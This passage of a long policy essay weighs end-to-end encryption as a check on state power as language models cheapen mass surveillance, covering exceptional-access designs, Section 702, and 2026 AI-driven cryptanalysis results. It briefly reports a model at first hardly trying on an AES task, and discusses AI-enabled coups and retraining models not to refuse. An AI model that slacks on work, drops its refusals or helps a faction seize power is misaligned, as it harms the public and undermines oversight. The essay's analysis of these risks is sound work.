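| Client-side scanning | Almost nothing | The software maker, mostly once | Anyone can find the scanner, but not easily what it seeks |
| Savage's self-escrow | A seized phone and a wait | The manufacturer | The owner |
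| JJE | A seized phone and visits to strangers | Custodians and delegates | The delegates |
| Crumple zones | $1,000 to $1 million per message | Nobody, once installed | Nobody outside the agency |

A government in the 1990s that obtained every escrowed key would still have needed people to read the messages, so the need for human readers limited surveillance even under a bad access design. By the earlier estimate for a country of 50 million, a language model cuts the cost of that reading from almost $7 billion a year to about $11 million.

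Supporters of escrow or the ghost proposal could once reasonably say that no agency had enough staff to abuse that access against everyone. They now have to rely on warrants and on companies' refusal to help. Both can work, but a legislature can rewrite the rules for warrants, and companies may have little choice if the law changes. An access design therefore has to limit abuse by itself, without the help that limited staffing used to provide.

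Savage's design and JJE come closest, because seizing phones and visiting strangers take human effort that language models don't replace. They are also less useful to investigators, who would still be unable to read messages in transit or receive tips about unknown abusers. Engineering alone won't settle that trade-off. Monteiro reports that researchers on both sides of the debate, including Savage, agree that no existing proposal is ready for billions of phones. He also argues that security is not the only objection to these proposals.

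Crumple zones can give access to messages in transit and still make mass reading expensive, but the price of opening a message falls as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halves every 18 months, as Wright assumed, a message that costs $1,000 to open today will cost $250 in three years and about $10 in ten. Wright saw some good in this, because detectives could return to an old murder once they could afford to decrypt the evidence. A government that had stored a whole population's encrypted messages could also wait until it could afford to read them.

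App makers could keep new messages expensive to crack by making the puzzles harder every year, but a later government could order them to make the puzzles easier. Wright says society could raise or lower the price after a public debate. Making each key ten bits shorter would cut the cost of cracking a message from $1,000 to about $1, and users would see no change in the app.

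## By 2026: the case for encryption as a limit on state power

Crumple zones would let any future government change the price of reading private messages. Many supporters of end-to-end encryption want it because it gives governments no such control. They see it as a structural check, a limit on power that works by making an action expensive or technically impossible, whatever the people in office intend.

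Phillip Rogaway, a computer scientist at the University of California, Davis, made the best-known academic case for this idea in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015). He wrote that cryptography "rearranges power", so designing it is political whether or not the designers intend it to be. He described surveillance as an instrument of power that had become so cheap that watching everybody cost less than working out whom to watch. Police officials, by contrast, tend to describe privacy as an individual good and security as a collective one, which suggests that society should trade one for the other. Rogaway thought only some cryptography helped the weak. In identity-based encryption, for example, a central authority can produce every user's secret key.

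Language models have since made the reading cheap as well. With them included, the argument runs roughly like this, though no single author puts it in exactly these terms:

1. A government that wants to hold power against opposition needs to know who is organising.
2. Mass analysis of the population's messages supplies that knowledge.
3. Mass analysis used to need many people, and any of them could refuse or leak.
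4. AI removes most of those people.
5. End-to-end encryption keeps the cost of getting readable messages high, whoever governs.

If all five are true, encryption preserves a limit on governments that AI would otherwise remove.

### Knowing who is organising

Governments seem to care more about organising than about complaints. In 2013 the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts compared the Chinese social media posts that censors deleted with the ones they left alone. The censors often left up harsh criticism of officials but deleted posts about events that might draw a crowd, even when those posts supported the government. Democracies have wanted to know about organising too. In the 1960s the FBI tapped Martin Luther King Jr.'s phones and bugged his hotel rooms, then used what it heard to try to discredit him.

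But knowing who the organisers are doesn't always stop them. The Stasi had informers throughout East Germany's opposition groups, and on 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people still marched through Leipzig while the security forces stood by. A government can also suppress protest without knowing who the organisers are, by shutting down the internet, banning gatherings or firing into a crowd. These methods are more conspicuous than arresting 50 people at home the week before, and they anger people who weren't involved. So a government doesn't strictly need to know who is organising, but it can hold power much more easily if it does.

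Criminals also use encryption to organise, and officials who plan to break the law or seize power might do the same. In the 2025 Signal group about air strikes on Yemen, some messages were set to delete themselves, although federal law requires officials to preserve such records.

A legislature can hold officials to account without searching anyone else's phone. It can require them to do government business on systems that keep records, and punish those who don't. Mass analysis of private messages would be a poor defence against officials anyway, because the results would go to whoever ran the security services, and those people would probably be among the plotters in a coup from the top.

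Encryption deprives the police of both evidence and tips, though its effect on convictions is less clear. Pieter Hartel and Rolf van Wegberg examined 3,214 Dutch court cases from 2015 to 2019 and found that prosecutors did about as well against offenders who used encrypted communication as against those who didn't. However, the study covered only cases that came to trial, which leaves out every suspect the police never identified. Anyone who argues for encryption has to accept some harm to law enforcement and claim that it is worth bearing. How convincing that is depends a lot on how likely you think your own government is to become abusive.

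### What reading everyone's messages adds

Organisers are rarer than critics, so they are harder to pick out. Suppose one person in 2,000 is organising protests in a country of 50 million. With the error rates assumed earlier for terrorists and critics, a model would flag about 524,500 people, of whom roughly one in 21 would be an organiser. That accuracy is far too low for a court, but a repressive government could still use the list.

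A movement is also vulnerable because many people have to stay hidden at once. If a planning group has k members, and the government has a separate chance c of identifying each of them, then:

**chance that the government finds nobody = (1 − c)ᵏ**

| Chance of identifying each member | Chance that all 50 members stay hidden |
|---|---|
| 1% | 61% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 10% | 0.5% |

The percentages are invented, and the risks aren't independent, since one member's messages usually name others. Still, a fairly small improvement in what the government knows can make a group of this size almost impossible to hide.

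People who know that software reads their messages will write less and meet more. Researchers found that people made fewer web searches about terrorism after the Snowden disclosures, although such searches were legal. A movement that can only plan face to face grows slowly, which may help the government nearly as much as a list of its members would.

Metadata is a bigger problem for the argument, because encryption leaves most contact records exposed, and these can already show who is at the centre of a group. A contact map may show that a woman messages 40 people every evening, but only her messages show whether she is planning a strike or running a choir. Without them, the government has to investigate her or guess. Encryption therefore limits what the government knows but doesn't leave it ignorant. The same argument is an equally good reason to hide metadata, which most popular apps protect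 much less thoroughly than content.

### The people who could refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson and colleagues, explains that anyone trying to take or keep power has always needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and fails if enough of these people refuse. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Davidson and colleagues worry that a small group could replace those people with AI systems that obey it. The report is mainly about AI that would do the work of soldiers and civil servants, but the reasoning also applies to replacing the people who read intercepted messages.

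Surveillance staff have a mixed record of refusing. The CIA's general counsel got his agency to stop monitoring phone calls for the NSA, and insiders exposed the NSA's programmes and Unit 8200's language model. But SHAMROCK ran for almost 30 years with the telegraph companies' help, and tens of thousands of Stasi officers carried out their work. The CIA's objector was a lawyer and Snowden was a technical contractor. Neither spent his days reading or listening to communications, so replacing the people who do with AI wouldn't necessarily remove those most likely to object.

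Numbers still matter for leaks. If each of n people has a chance p of leaking in a given year, then:

**chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If each staff member has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking in a given year, a programme with 10,000 staff has a 63% chance of a leak each year. With 100 staff, the chance is about 1%. Agencies choose people for their loyalty and tell most of them only part of what the programme does, so the chance per person could be much lower, but a smaller staff would still be less likely to leak.

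Governments can also cut people out of the surveillance process without AI. Barez and colleagues describe India's Central Monitoring System, which lets the government tap communications without going through the phone companies, so no company lawyer has to see an order. The person under surveillance has no way of knowing about it.

They also list the features that make AI surveillance politically dangerous, including mass data collection, opaque reasoning, automated decisions and "no human in the loop". The last of these describes where the technology is heading better than it describes every system in use. In the Israeli case, commanders still chose whom to arrest, and soldiers still had to arrest them. People are also needed to keep the computers running and guard the prisoners.

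Software can deliver milder punishments by itself. In July 2026, Schneier and Jon Penney imagined AI systems that would notice any offence, add it to the offender's government record and immediately issue a fine, like speed cameras for every rule (the piece is listed in Schneier's *Essays in the Category "Privacy and Surveillance"*). A government could use similar systems to block a critic's bank card, and hardly anyone would need to take part.

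AI has therefore replaced many of the people who read private communications for governments, and could replace the clerks who issue fines, but it hasn't yet replaced the police who make arrests. The police remain a check on the government, though probably a weaker one than they seem, because an officer sent to arrest one stranger sees much less of what the government is doing than people reading a city's letters do.

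In principle, an AI model could refuse as well. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train their models not to help with coups. But ChatGPT's answers in Hussain's tests aren't encouraging, and a government with an open-weight model can retrain it not to refuse.

### Keeping access expensive, whoever governs

In 2025, Schneier described Apple's encrypted backups as protected by "mathematics—cryptography—and not policy". A new minister can quickly change a policy without changing the mathematics.

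Messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Signal also use forward secrecy, in which the phones agree on a new key for each session and soon delete it. Somebody who gets a phone's long-term key next year therefore can't use it to decrypt messages recorded today. Monteiro contrasts this with PGP, where one stolen key can decrypt every email encrypted with it. Even if a later government changes the law, it can't make a company hand over session keys that have been deleted.

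Records often outlast the governments that collect them. Before 1940 the Dutch population register recorded people's religion for ordinary administrative purposes, and the German occupiers then used it to find Jews. If a country has a 2% chance each year of getting a government that would search stored messages to find its critics, its chance of getting at least one such government over 30 years is about 45%. The 2% is a guess, but Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 count of 42 countries that were becoming more autocratic, many of which are or used to be democracies.

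Governments can still ban the apps that people get encryption from, so it is too strong to say that encryption limits state power "whoever governs." According to Monteiro, Brazilian courts ordered the suspension of WhatsApp in 2015 after it introduced end-to-end encryption. The country's Supreme Court stayed the order but still hasn't decided the constitutional case. Even without a ban, Britain got Apple to withdraw its strongest backup encryption from new users.

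Unlike a wiretap, a ban on a popular app can't be secret, because millions of people notice when the app stops working, including people who voted for the government. Programmers can still write encryption software and a determined minority will still use it, but as Zimmermann warned in 1991, using it makes them stand out. If a government is willing to accept the political backlash, encryption does little for ordinary people beyond protecting old conversations that nobody has kept in readable form and giving the public some warning.

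Encryption also depends on a few large companies, which decide what billions of phones encrypt and can send new software to any of them. Users can't easily check the software they receive. The FBI and the Australian police secretly ran an encrypted messaging service called ANOM for more than two years and read the messages of the criminals who used it.

Critics are right that this is a lot of power, but most of it comes from running the platform rather than encrypting it. A company that keeps readable copies of messages can do all the same things and also read them. Published source code would make misuse easier to detect, and if rival apps could exchange messages, people could leave a company they no longer trusted without losing touch with their friends. Neither would stop a government from pressuring the biggest companies first.

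Encryption also depends on sound mathematics. In *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (December 2026), Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy wrote that new findings about encryption algorithms were serious, but that better algorithms were already available.

### Why security isn't the whole objection

Opponents of exceptional access usually argue that any way in for the police will also let in criminals and foreign spies. Monteiro accepts this but thinks it can't be their whole objection. If it were, they would have to drop their opposition as soon as engineers built a safe enough system.

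They would also have to accept some strange bargains. Monteiro imagines a law that makes every phone store a protected copy of its passcode for the police, as in Savage's design, and in return forbids the police to buy hacking tools. Hacking companies would lose an important source of income, so fewer people would have a reason to keep flaws in phones secret. Manufacturers might then fix more of those flaws, and everyone's phone could end up safer. If privacy were only a matter of security, this law would expand the right to privacy, even though it gave the state a way into every phone. Monteiro doesn't claim that the law would make phones safer overall, only that its net effect on security shouldn't settle the question.

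He finds signs of a deeper objection in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), a critique of scanning on people's phones by Harold Abelson and colleagues. They found plenty of flaws in Apple's plan but didn't claim it was less secure than the usual scanning of photos on a company's servers. Their main objection seems to have been that it would search everybody all the time without suspicion. They also complained that it made surveillance cheap, whereas democratic societies make searches costly.

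Monteiro deliberately doesn't say what a fuller account of privacy would be. One candidate is the argument that an access mandate is objectionable because of what it lets a government do to everyone, even if no thief ever gets in. This argument also explains why critics of crumple zones, as Monteiro notes, attacked the design's security and secrecy but not its premise that surveillance should be expensive.

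Another candidate is the principle of cryptographic justice, which dates from 2023 and holds that encryption laws should help people with less power protect themselves from domination. In republican philosophy, domination means living under a power that someone could use against you arbitrarily, even if they never do. The principle is meant to complement legal tests such as necessity and proportionality, which officials can bend by choosing which harms to count.

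But "comparatively little power" can also be read in different ways. When an adult grooms a child through an encrypted app, the child has less power than the adult, and the adult has less than the state. The same encryption rule will apply to all of them. The principle is useful for getting lawmakers to ask who gains power from a rule, but it doesn't resolve cases where two vulnerable groups need opposite things.

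### Law as the alternative: Section 702

Unlike encryption, law can protect metadata, give people a remedy if the state spies on them illegally, and let the police search one suspect without exposing his neighbours. Section 702, an American surveillance law, shows how well legal limits work when an intelligence agency badly wants the data.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, lets intelligence agencies compel American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the communications of foreigners whom they believe to be abroad. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the agencies use it on hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, and that the government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. If one of those foreigners writes to an American, the agencies also get the American's messages and can search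 for them without a warrant.

The House of Representatives failed to extend Section 702 on 11 June 2026, and the law lapsed the next day for the first time, but the surveillance continued. The court that oversees the programme had already approved it through March 2027, and that approval outlives the law, according to *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) by EPIC, an American privacy group. In November the attorney general and the heads of the intelligence community and the CIA asked Congress to restore Section 702. As of 18 November, nobody had settled whether it would go into the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Some senior Democrats wanted to renew it before the newly elected Congress took over (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before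 New Congress*, 2026).

A large surveillance programme can therefore continue for at least nine months after its legal basis expires. This weakens the case for law as a check, although Congress did at least vote on the programme in public, which few countries allow.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* explains that the programme's detailed rules required the court to make sure that procedures for searching the data respected the Fourth Amendment, and placed extra restrictions on the FBI. But in testimony published by the Brennan Center, Goitein (2026) told Congress that FBI agents had used a search method that the government didn't track or audit. Nobody knows how many Americans they looked for this way, or how often they broke the rules. Reason's *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702* (2026) quotes Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat,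 complaining that the FBI wouldn't explain why certain searches had more than tripled. Rand Paul, a Republican senator, has similar worries, though his main example is an investigation of Republicans under the previous president.

Goitein wants Congress to require a warrant before officials can search for Americans' messages. Language models could make such a rule harder to apply. If an analyst asks a model to summarise a week of intercepts and pick out anyone planning a protest, the analyst hasn't searched for any particular American, but the answer may include dozens. Whether that counts as a search would depend on how Congress wrote the law. ARI, a group that campaigns on AI policy, argues in *Security Without a Blank Check* that AI makes reform more urgent, and supports the Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026, which includes a warrant requirement.

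End-to-end encryption limits the programme more bluntly, because a company that holds no keys has no readable messages to hand over, whether or not Congress has renewed the law and whether or not the sender is American. The proposed warrant rule would not protect a Brazilian or a German, and most of WhatsApp's users are outside the United States.

Schneier and Cohn describe how long the law took to stop the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. The government first justified the programme on the president's own authority. In 2006 it secretly switched to a new interpretation of the Patriot Act, and it admitted to the programme only after Snowden's disclosures in 2013. The court ruling against the programme came in 2015, almost 14 years after the September 11 attacks. The law's record here is bad, but encryption would not have helped, because the programme collected metadata, and only the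 law could stop it. The law has done less about data brokers. Schneier and Cohn note that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, recently confirmed that the bureau buys Americans' data from them and means to continue.

Laperruque (2026) surveyed nine experts for *Expert Views on Privacy and Civil Liberties 25 Years After September 11*. They generally agreed that Americans' rights had declined since 2001, but not on how much. Privacy specialists are not a neutral panel, but their assessment is still relevant because law was the main protection for anything unencrypted throughout that period.

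Courts and parliaments also can't limit a programme until they know about it. Barez and colleagues cite two systems that politicians learned about only after leaks, a Dutch one that scored people for welfare fraud and an American one that scored air travellers. If AI reduces the number of people who could leak, legal oversight will weaken too, even if the law doesn't change.

### Democracy or technology

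Philosophers and programmers have long disagreed about what should protect privacy. In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (1993), the programmer Eric Hughes told readers not to expect governments or companies to grant them privacy out of kindness. He said they would have to defend their privacy themselves by writing software.

Many republican philosophers look to democratic institutions instead. Philip Pettit, the best known of them, argues that people who live under a friendly despot aren't free, because the despot may change his mind. In 2014 Bryce Newell applied this idea to surveillance and argued that even a well-meant programme dominates people unless they can control it through democratic institutions. If he is right, the way to deal with an unaccountable agency is to make it accountable. Encryption doesn't do that, and nobody voted for it, which was also Varia's complaint about the companies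 that switched it on.

Yet Pettit's despot is at least as good an argument for technology. If freedom means not having to rely on the ruler's goodwill, a barrier that survives a change of ruler is worth having. In most democracies, the secret ballot is already such a barrier. It makes it practically impossible to find out how somebody voted, and the police can't get a warrant for that information however serious the crime. Lawmakers could have relied on punishing people who bully voters, but they chose a method that also constrains honest officials.

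The comparison with the secret ballot is imperfect, because people can use encrypted messages, unlike ballots, to plan a murder. It is still a reason to reject the charge that encryption is inherently undemocratic, since a parliament can vote openly to put something beyond the government's reach.

In practice, encryption and legal limits on surveillance depend on each other. Companies can offer strong encryption only where the law allows it, and people campaigning against a surveillance law need a private way to talk. Encryption also protects people in the years before courts rule on new kinds of surveillance.

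Limits set by AI companies are weaker than encryption, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed. A company can withhold only its own model, while encryption keeps messages unreadable to every model, including those a government has downloaded and retrained. But company limits can cover material that encryption misses, such as location data bought from brokers.

### A vulnerable world

Widespread encryption could be a mistake even if all five premises are true, because there may be grave dangers that only pervasive monitoring can prevent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explored this possibility in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been good for humanity or a mixture of good and bad. A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that discovers it.

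Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb at home from glass, metal and a battery. Among billions of people, somebody would want to use one, and threats of punishment wouldn't deter everybody. He argues that such a civilisation could survive only if it became extremely good at stopping individuals before they acted.

Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would watch the recordings and alert a human officer to anything suspicious. He doesn't recommend building this now. He also accepts that preparing such a system and leaving it switched off would be risky, because the wrong people might switch it on.

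The objection is serious because the case for encryption depends on a guess about which danger is greater, and a new weapon could change the answer. But it is a weaker argument for reading private messages than it first appears. Someone who works alone doesn't need to tell anyone their plans, which is presumably why Bostrom's tags monitor people's hands. The monitoring would also have to be almost perfect. If 500 people tried to build the bomb and the system caught 99% of them, five would still succeed. A government trying to stop those five would need cameras in every room, and encrypted messages would be a fairly small obstacle.

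Narrower controls are available for many dangers. Governments can restrict the materials for a weapon, and companies that make DNA to order can check what customers request. These measures target the dangerous step without monitoring everyone's conversations. Bostrom could correctly reply that they would fail against a bomb made from household materials. If someone discovered such a weapon, people might have to give up private messaging and many other freedoms.

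Nobody has discovered such a danger so far, whereas many governments spy on their critics. A mass surveillance system built in advance would also be hard to remove if the danger never came, because it would expose the people organising against it.

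## Late 2026: AI attacks on cryptography

Encryption can limit a government only while nobody can quickly break the mathematics behind it. During 2026 AI models began to find new weaknesses in that mathematics. None of the published results lets anyone read the messages people send today, but on 2 December US agencies warned of further discoveries that they did not describe.

### Keys, ciphers and signatures

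A messaging app uses mathematics for three different jobs:

| Job | Common methods | What a break would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a secret key | RSA, elliptic curves, lattices | Reading recorded messages |
| Scrambling the messages | AES and similar ciphers | Reading recorded messages |
| Proving who someone is | Signatures using RSA, elliptic curves or lattices | Impersonating someone from then on |

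Ana can't just send Ben a secret key, because anyone watching the network could copy it. Public-key cryptography solves this with calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. In RSA, Ben publishes a number made by multiplying two large primes. Ana uses it to encrypt a secret key, and only someone who knows the primes can decrypt it. With elliptic curves, each phone picks a secret number, does a calculation with it and sends the result. Each phone then combines its own secret with the other's result to get the same key. An eavesdropper sees the two results but can't work backwards to the secrets.

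A large quantum computer could solve both of these problems. Post-quantum methods therefore use different problems, mostly involving lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The main standard for agreeing on keys this way is ML-KEM, from the US standards institute NIST.

Once the phones share a key, they encrypt the messages with a symmetric cipher, which uses the same key to scramble and unscramble them. *Prepping for post-quantum*, a guide by Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, explains that quantum computers mainly threaten the key agreement. The rest of today's web encryption is mostly safe from them.

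The phones send the public half of the key agreement over the network, so an agency can record it along with the encrypted messages. If the agency later learns how to reverse the mathematics, it can calculate the key from the public half and read everything the key protected. Forward secrecy doesn't prevent this, because the agency can recalculate the deleted session keys from the recording.

A forged signature is less useful against old messages. It could let an attacker pose as Ben's phone or a bank's website, but only while the conversation is happening.

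### HAWK and AES in July

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks found by its model Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a lattice-based signature method that NIST was considering as a standard and that had survived two years of expert review. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. Earlier work had proved that such a symmetry would allow an attack, but not that anyone could find the symmetry.

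The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher supervising it was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave advice on managing the project. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Estimates for the larger versions fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² (The Hacker News, 2026), both still far more steps than any computer can perform.

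HAWK was still a candidate, so nobody had deployed it. Even if millions of people had been using it, the attack would not have decrypted their old messages, because HAWK only produces signatures.

The other attack was on AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to gauge its safety margin. The model made the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. That attack still requires the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ texts chosen by the attacker, so it is impossible in practice even against the weakened cipher. It doesn't work on the full cipher.

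At first Claude hardly tried, because it thought there was "nothing easy to find" in such a well-studied cipher. It needed a few messages of encouragement and about a week to find an attack. Two researchers then spent nearly a month checking that the attack was correct.

Less-studied ciphers did worse. Claude found an attack on LEA, a cipher for small devices, when it was reduced to 13 of its 24 rounds. The attack recovers the key in under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic expects that many ciphers in use have had too little scrutiny and may have undiscovered weaknesses. Messaging apps therefore have a reason to use well-studied ciphers, as popular apps already do.

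The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought this "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis". Standards bodies were still choosing new methods, so AI could expose the bad ones before anyone relied on them. But that doesn't protect messages people have already sent.

### RSA in September and November

In September, Stephen Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics processors. He then factored RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number. Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that the work took ten days and about 30 years of processor time.

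Modern RSA keys have at least 2,048 bits. By the usual estimate for the best public factoring method, factoring a 2,048-bit number takes about 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896, or roughly a trillion processor-years. Claude made a known method easier to run, which is useful, but closing a gap that large would take a new method.

In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to reduce the computation needed to attack 1,024-bit RSA. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that one is for forging signatures and the other for factoring the keys, and that keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure. Forging one signature takes four billion queries, and DeepMind cut the computation required by a factor of 3.5, according to Antipov (2026) in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки.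 ИИ испытал границы RSA*.

Few systems should still use 1,024-bit keys, but many websites did until the early 2010s. They often encrypted all their visitors' session keys with one RSA key, without forward secrecy, so anyone who recorded that traffic and now factors the key can read all of it. Easier factoring therefore threatens archives of old traffic more than anything people send today.

### The lattice attack

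By the last weekend of November there were rumours that an AI company had broken RSA-2048, and Elon Musk repeated them. On Monday 30 November Germany's cybersecurity agency announced that it was reviewing the claim, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*.

Anthropic published results that day on a quantum algorithm for lattice problems of the kind that ML-KEM relies on. It had found the algorithm using unreleased Claude models and had shared the results on 16 November with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 outside experts.

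The algorithm is "quasi-polynomial", meaning that its running time grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than that of earlier attacks. As a simplified example, suppose an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps and a new one takes 2 to the power of (log₂ n)². If n doubles from 1,024 to 2,048, the old attack's exponent also doubles, while the new one's rises only from 100 to 121.

This simplified formula leaves out constants that are enormous in the real algorithm. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the computation required "galactic". Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest version of ML-KEM. The older attacks need far less computation, though still too much to be practical. The new attack gains its advantage as n grows, but ML-KEM keeps n at 256 and its stronger versions add more components instead.

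Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice method. It also found no better attack of any kind on unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but have fewer patterns to exploit. CIRG counts this as evidence in favour of unstructured lattices. Other researchers had recently used an OpenAI result to design slightly faster attacks for ordinary computers on structured lattices.

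Anthropic said its findings "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", which seems fair. CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether an improved attack will ever work against the versions people use. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organisations that already use ML-KEM to do nothing for now, because they are more likely to lose data through a mistake in a rushed change.

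CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, since a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves far more easily than it could run the new attack. It also recommends hybrids, which combine two methods so that an attacker has to break both, and software that makes it easy to replace a method that fails.

### The warnings of 2 December

Two days later the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They judged that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told the operators of sensitive government systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods.

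Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the advice in a joint statement the same day. They did so after private briefings, according to *Tech giants join U.S. in urgent encryption warning* (Sabin and Olson, 2026).

On Tuesday, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told Nolan (2026), in *‘This isn’t over’*, that the breakthroughs AI companies had announced were "notably absent" of anything that would compromise modern encryption. But on Wednesday he wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it’s a big deal." Torpey (2026), in *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning*, reports that when people asked which systems were affected, Prince told them to assume anything that used RSA or elliptic curves. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell by as much as 14%.

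Some experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to upgrade quickly (Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recommended "a measured approach" for most users (Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Critics accused Prince of scaremongering, and Landymore (2026), in *The CEO of Cloudflare Is “Vagueposting About the End of the Internet”*, points out that Cloudflare's shares rose by 15%.

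Prince clearly had something to gain, but his company also took on extra work. On 3 December, Cloudflare (2026) moved its own deadline for switching fully to post-quantum methods, from 2029 to 2027, citing research that AI had accelerated.

As of 3 December, officials had not said what the discoveries were. Matishak and Martin (2026) wrote in *Feds* that it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's lattice attack. The agencies probably meant something else, or at least something more, because they referred to several companies and told everyone to move to the lattice standards that Anthropic had just questioned.

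Another hint is that the NSA's guidance suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change. That would be strange advice if officials knew of a fast general way to factor large numbers, because such a method would probably break 3,072-bit keys almost as easily as 2,048-bit ones. The advice fits better with a partial weakness that larger keys could withstand. But this is weak evidence, because an agency trying to hide a complete break might also leave its usual advice unchanged.

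### Harvest now, decrypt later

The NSA also warned that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available". Engineers call this strategy "harvest now, decrypt later". Rules for Section 702 surveillance, which the *Guardian* published in 2013, let the NSA itself keep encrypted communications for as long as they were useful for codebreaking. There is no public evidence that any agency stores a whole population's encrypted chats.

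The agency could probably afford to store the encrypted messages. The country of 50 million people in the earlier examples sends two billion messages a day. If each takes up a kilobyte once encrypted, a year of messages would fill 730 terabytes. At an assumed $20 per terabyte, the disks would cost about $15,000, a sixth of the price of an average American wiretap. The agency would also need backups, staff and some way to separate the messages from the much larger flow of video, so the real cost would be higher, but still small for a government.

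Until recently, an archive like that would have been of limited use even after someone decrypted it. British agencies left 97% of the PRESTON intercepts unviewed, although they could already read them. An agency could now use a language model to search ten years of the country's messages for the answer to one question for about $15 million, at ten cents per million tokens. It could look for people whom nobody suspected when they wrote the messages, such as a judge who went to protests as a student. The agency could use old messages to blackmail someone or to work out who belongs to a movement, even though they are poor evidence of an attack planned for next week.

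How much of the archive the agency could open depends on how it breaks the encryption. Suppose the phones agree on one new key per person per day, which makes about 18 billion keys a year. If a quantum computer takes an hour to break each key, 1,000 such machines would need about 2,000 years to open one year of messages, so the agency would have to pick its targets. If someone instead finds a mathematical shortcut that breaks a key on an ordinary computer for one cent, the agency could open the whole year's messages for about $180 million.

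That shortcut cuts the access cost in the first section's formula for everybody at once, while the first quantum computers would cut it only for a few. AI could therefore weaken encryption as a limit on mass surveillance more than the first quantum computers would. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI research group quoted by Sabin and Olson, compare such a discovery to "handing every internet attacker a large, working quantum computer".

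Quantum computers may also arrive sooner than people expected. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* reports the company Oratomic's estimate that breaking a common elliptic curve would take only about 10,000 qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits.

### Which messages are already protected

Ryan lists Signal and iMessage among the systems that use ML-KEM. Signal introduced post-quantum key agreement for new conversations in September 2023, and in October 2025 it announced an upgrade that refreshes the post-quantum keys throughout a conversation. Apple added post-quantum key agreement to iMessage in March 2024.

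Both apps use hybrids that combine a lattice method with an elliptic curve. An attacker has to break both to read a message, so neither Anthropic's attack nor a secret break of elliptic curves would be enough alone.

WhatsApp's current position is less clear. It uses Signal's protocol, but Meta has to build Signal's upgrades into its own app. According to the description WhatsApp published in 2024, its encryption relied only on elliptic curves.

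| App | Post-quantum key agreement | Recordings that a break of elliptic curves would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | New conversations since September 2023 | Conversations begun earlier, until the phones agreed on new post-quantum keys |
| iMessage | Since March 2024, on updated devices | Older messages, and chats with devices that lack the update |
| WhatsApp | Not in the 2024 design | All end-to-end encrypted messages, up to whenever Meta upgrades |

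No update can protect a recording that already exists. For many people, the exposed period covers years of private conversation, going back to at least 2016 for WhatsApp users.

Decrypting those recordings would still be difficult. In Signal's protocol, each new key depends partly on the ones before it, so an agency would need a recording of the conversation from its start. It would also have to remove the outer layer of encryption between each phone and the company's server, unless it got the messages from the server.

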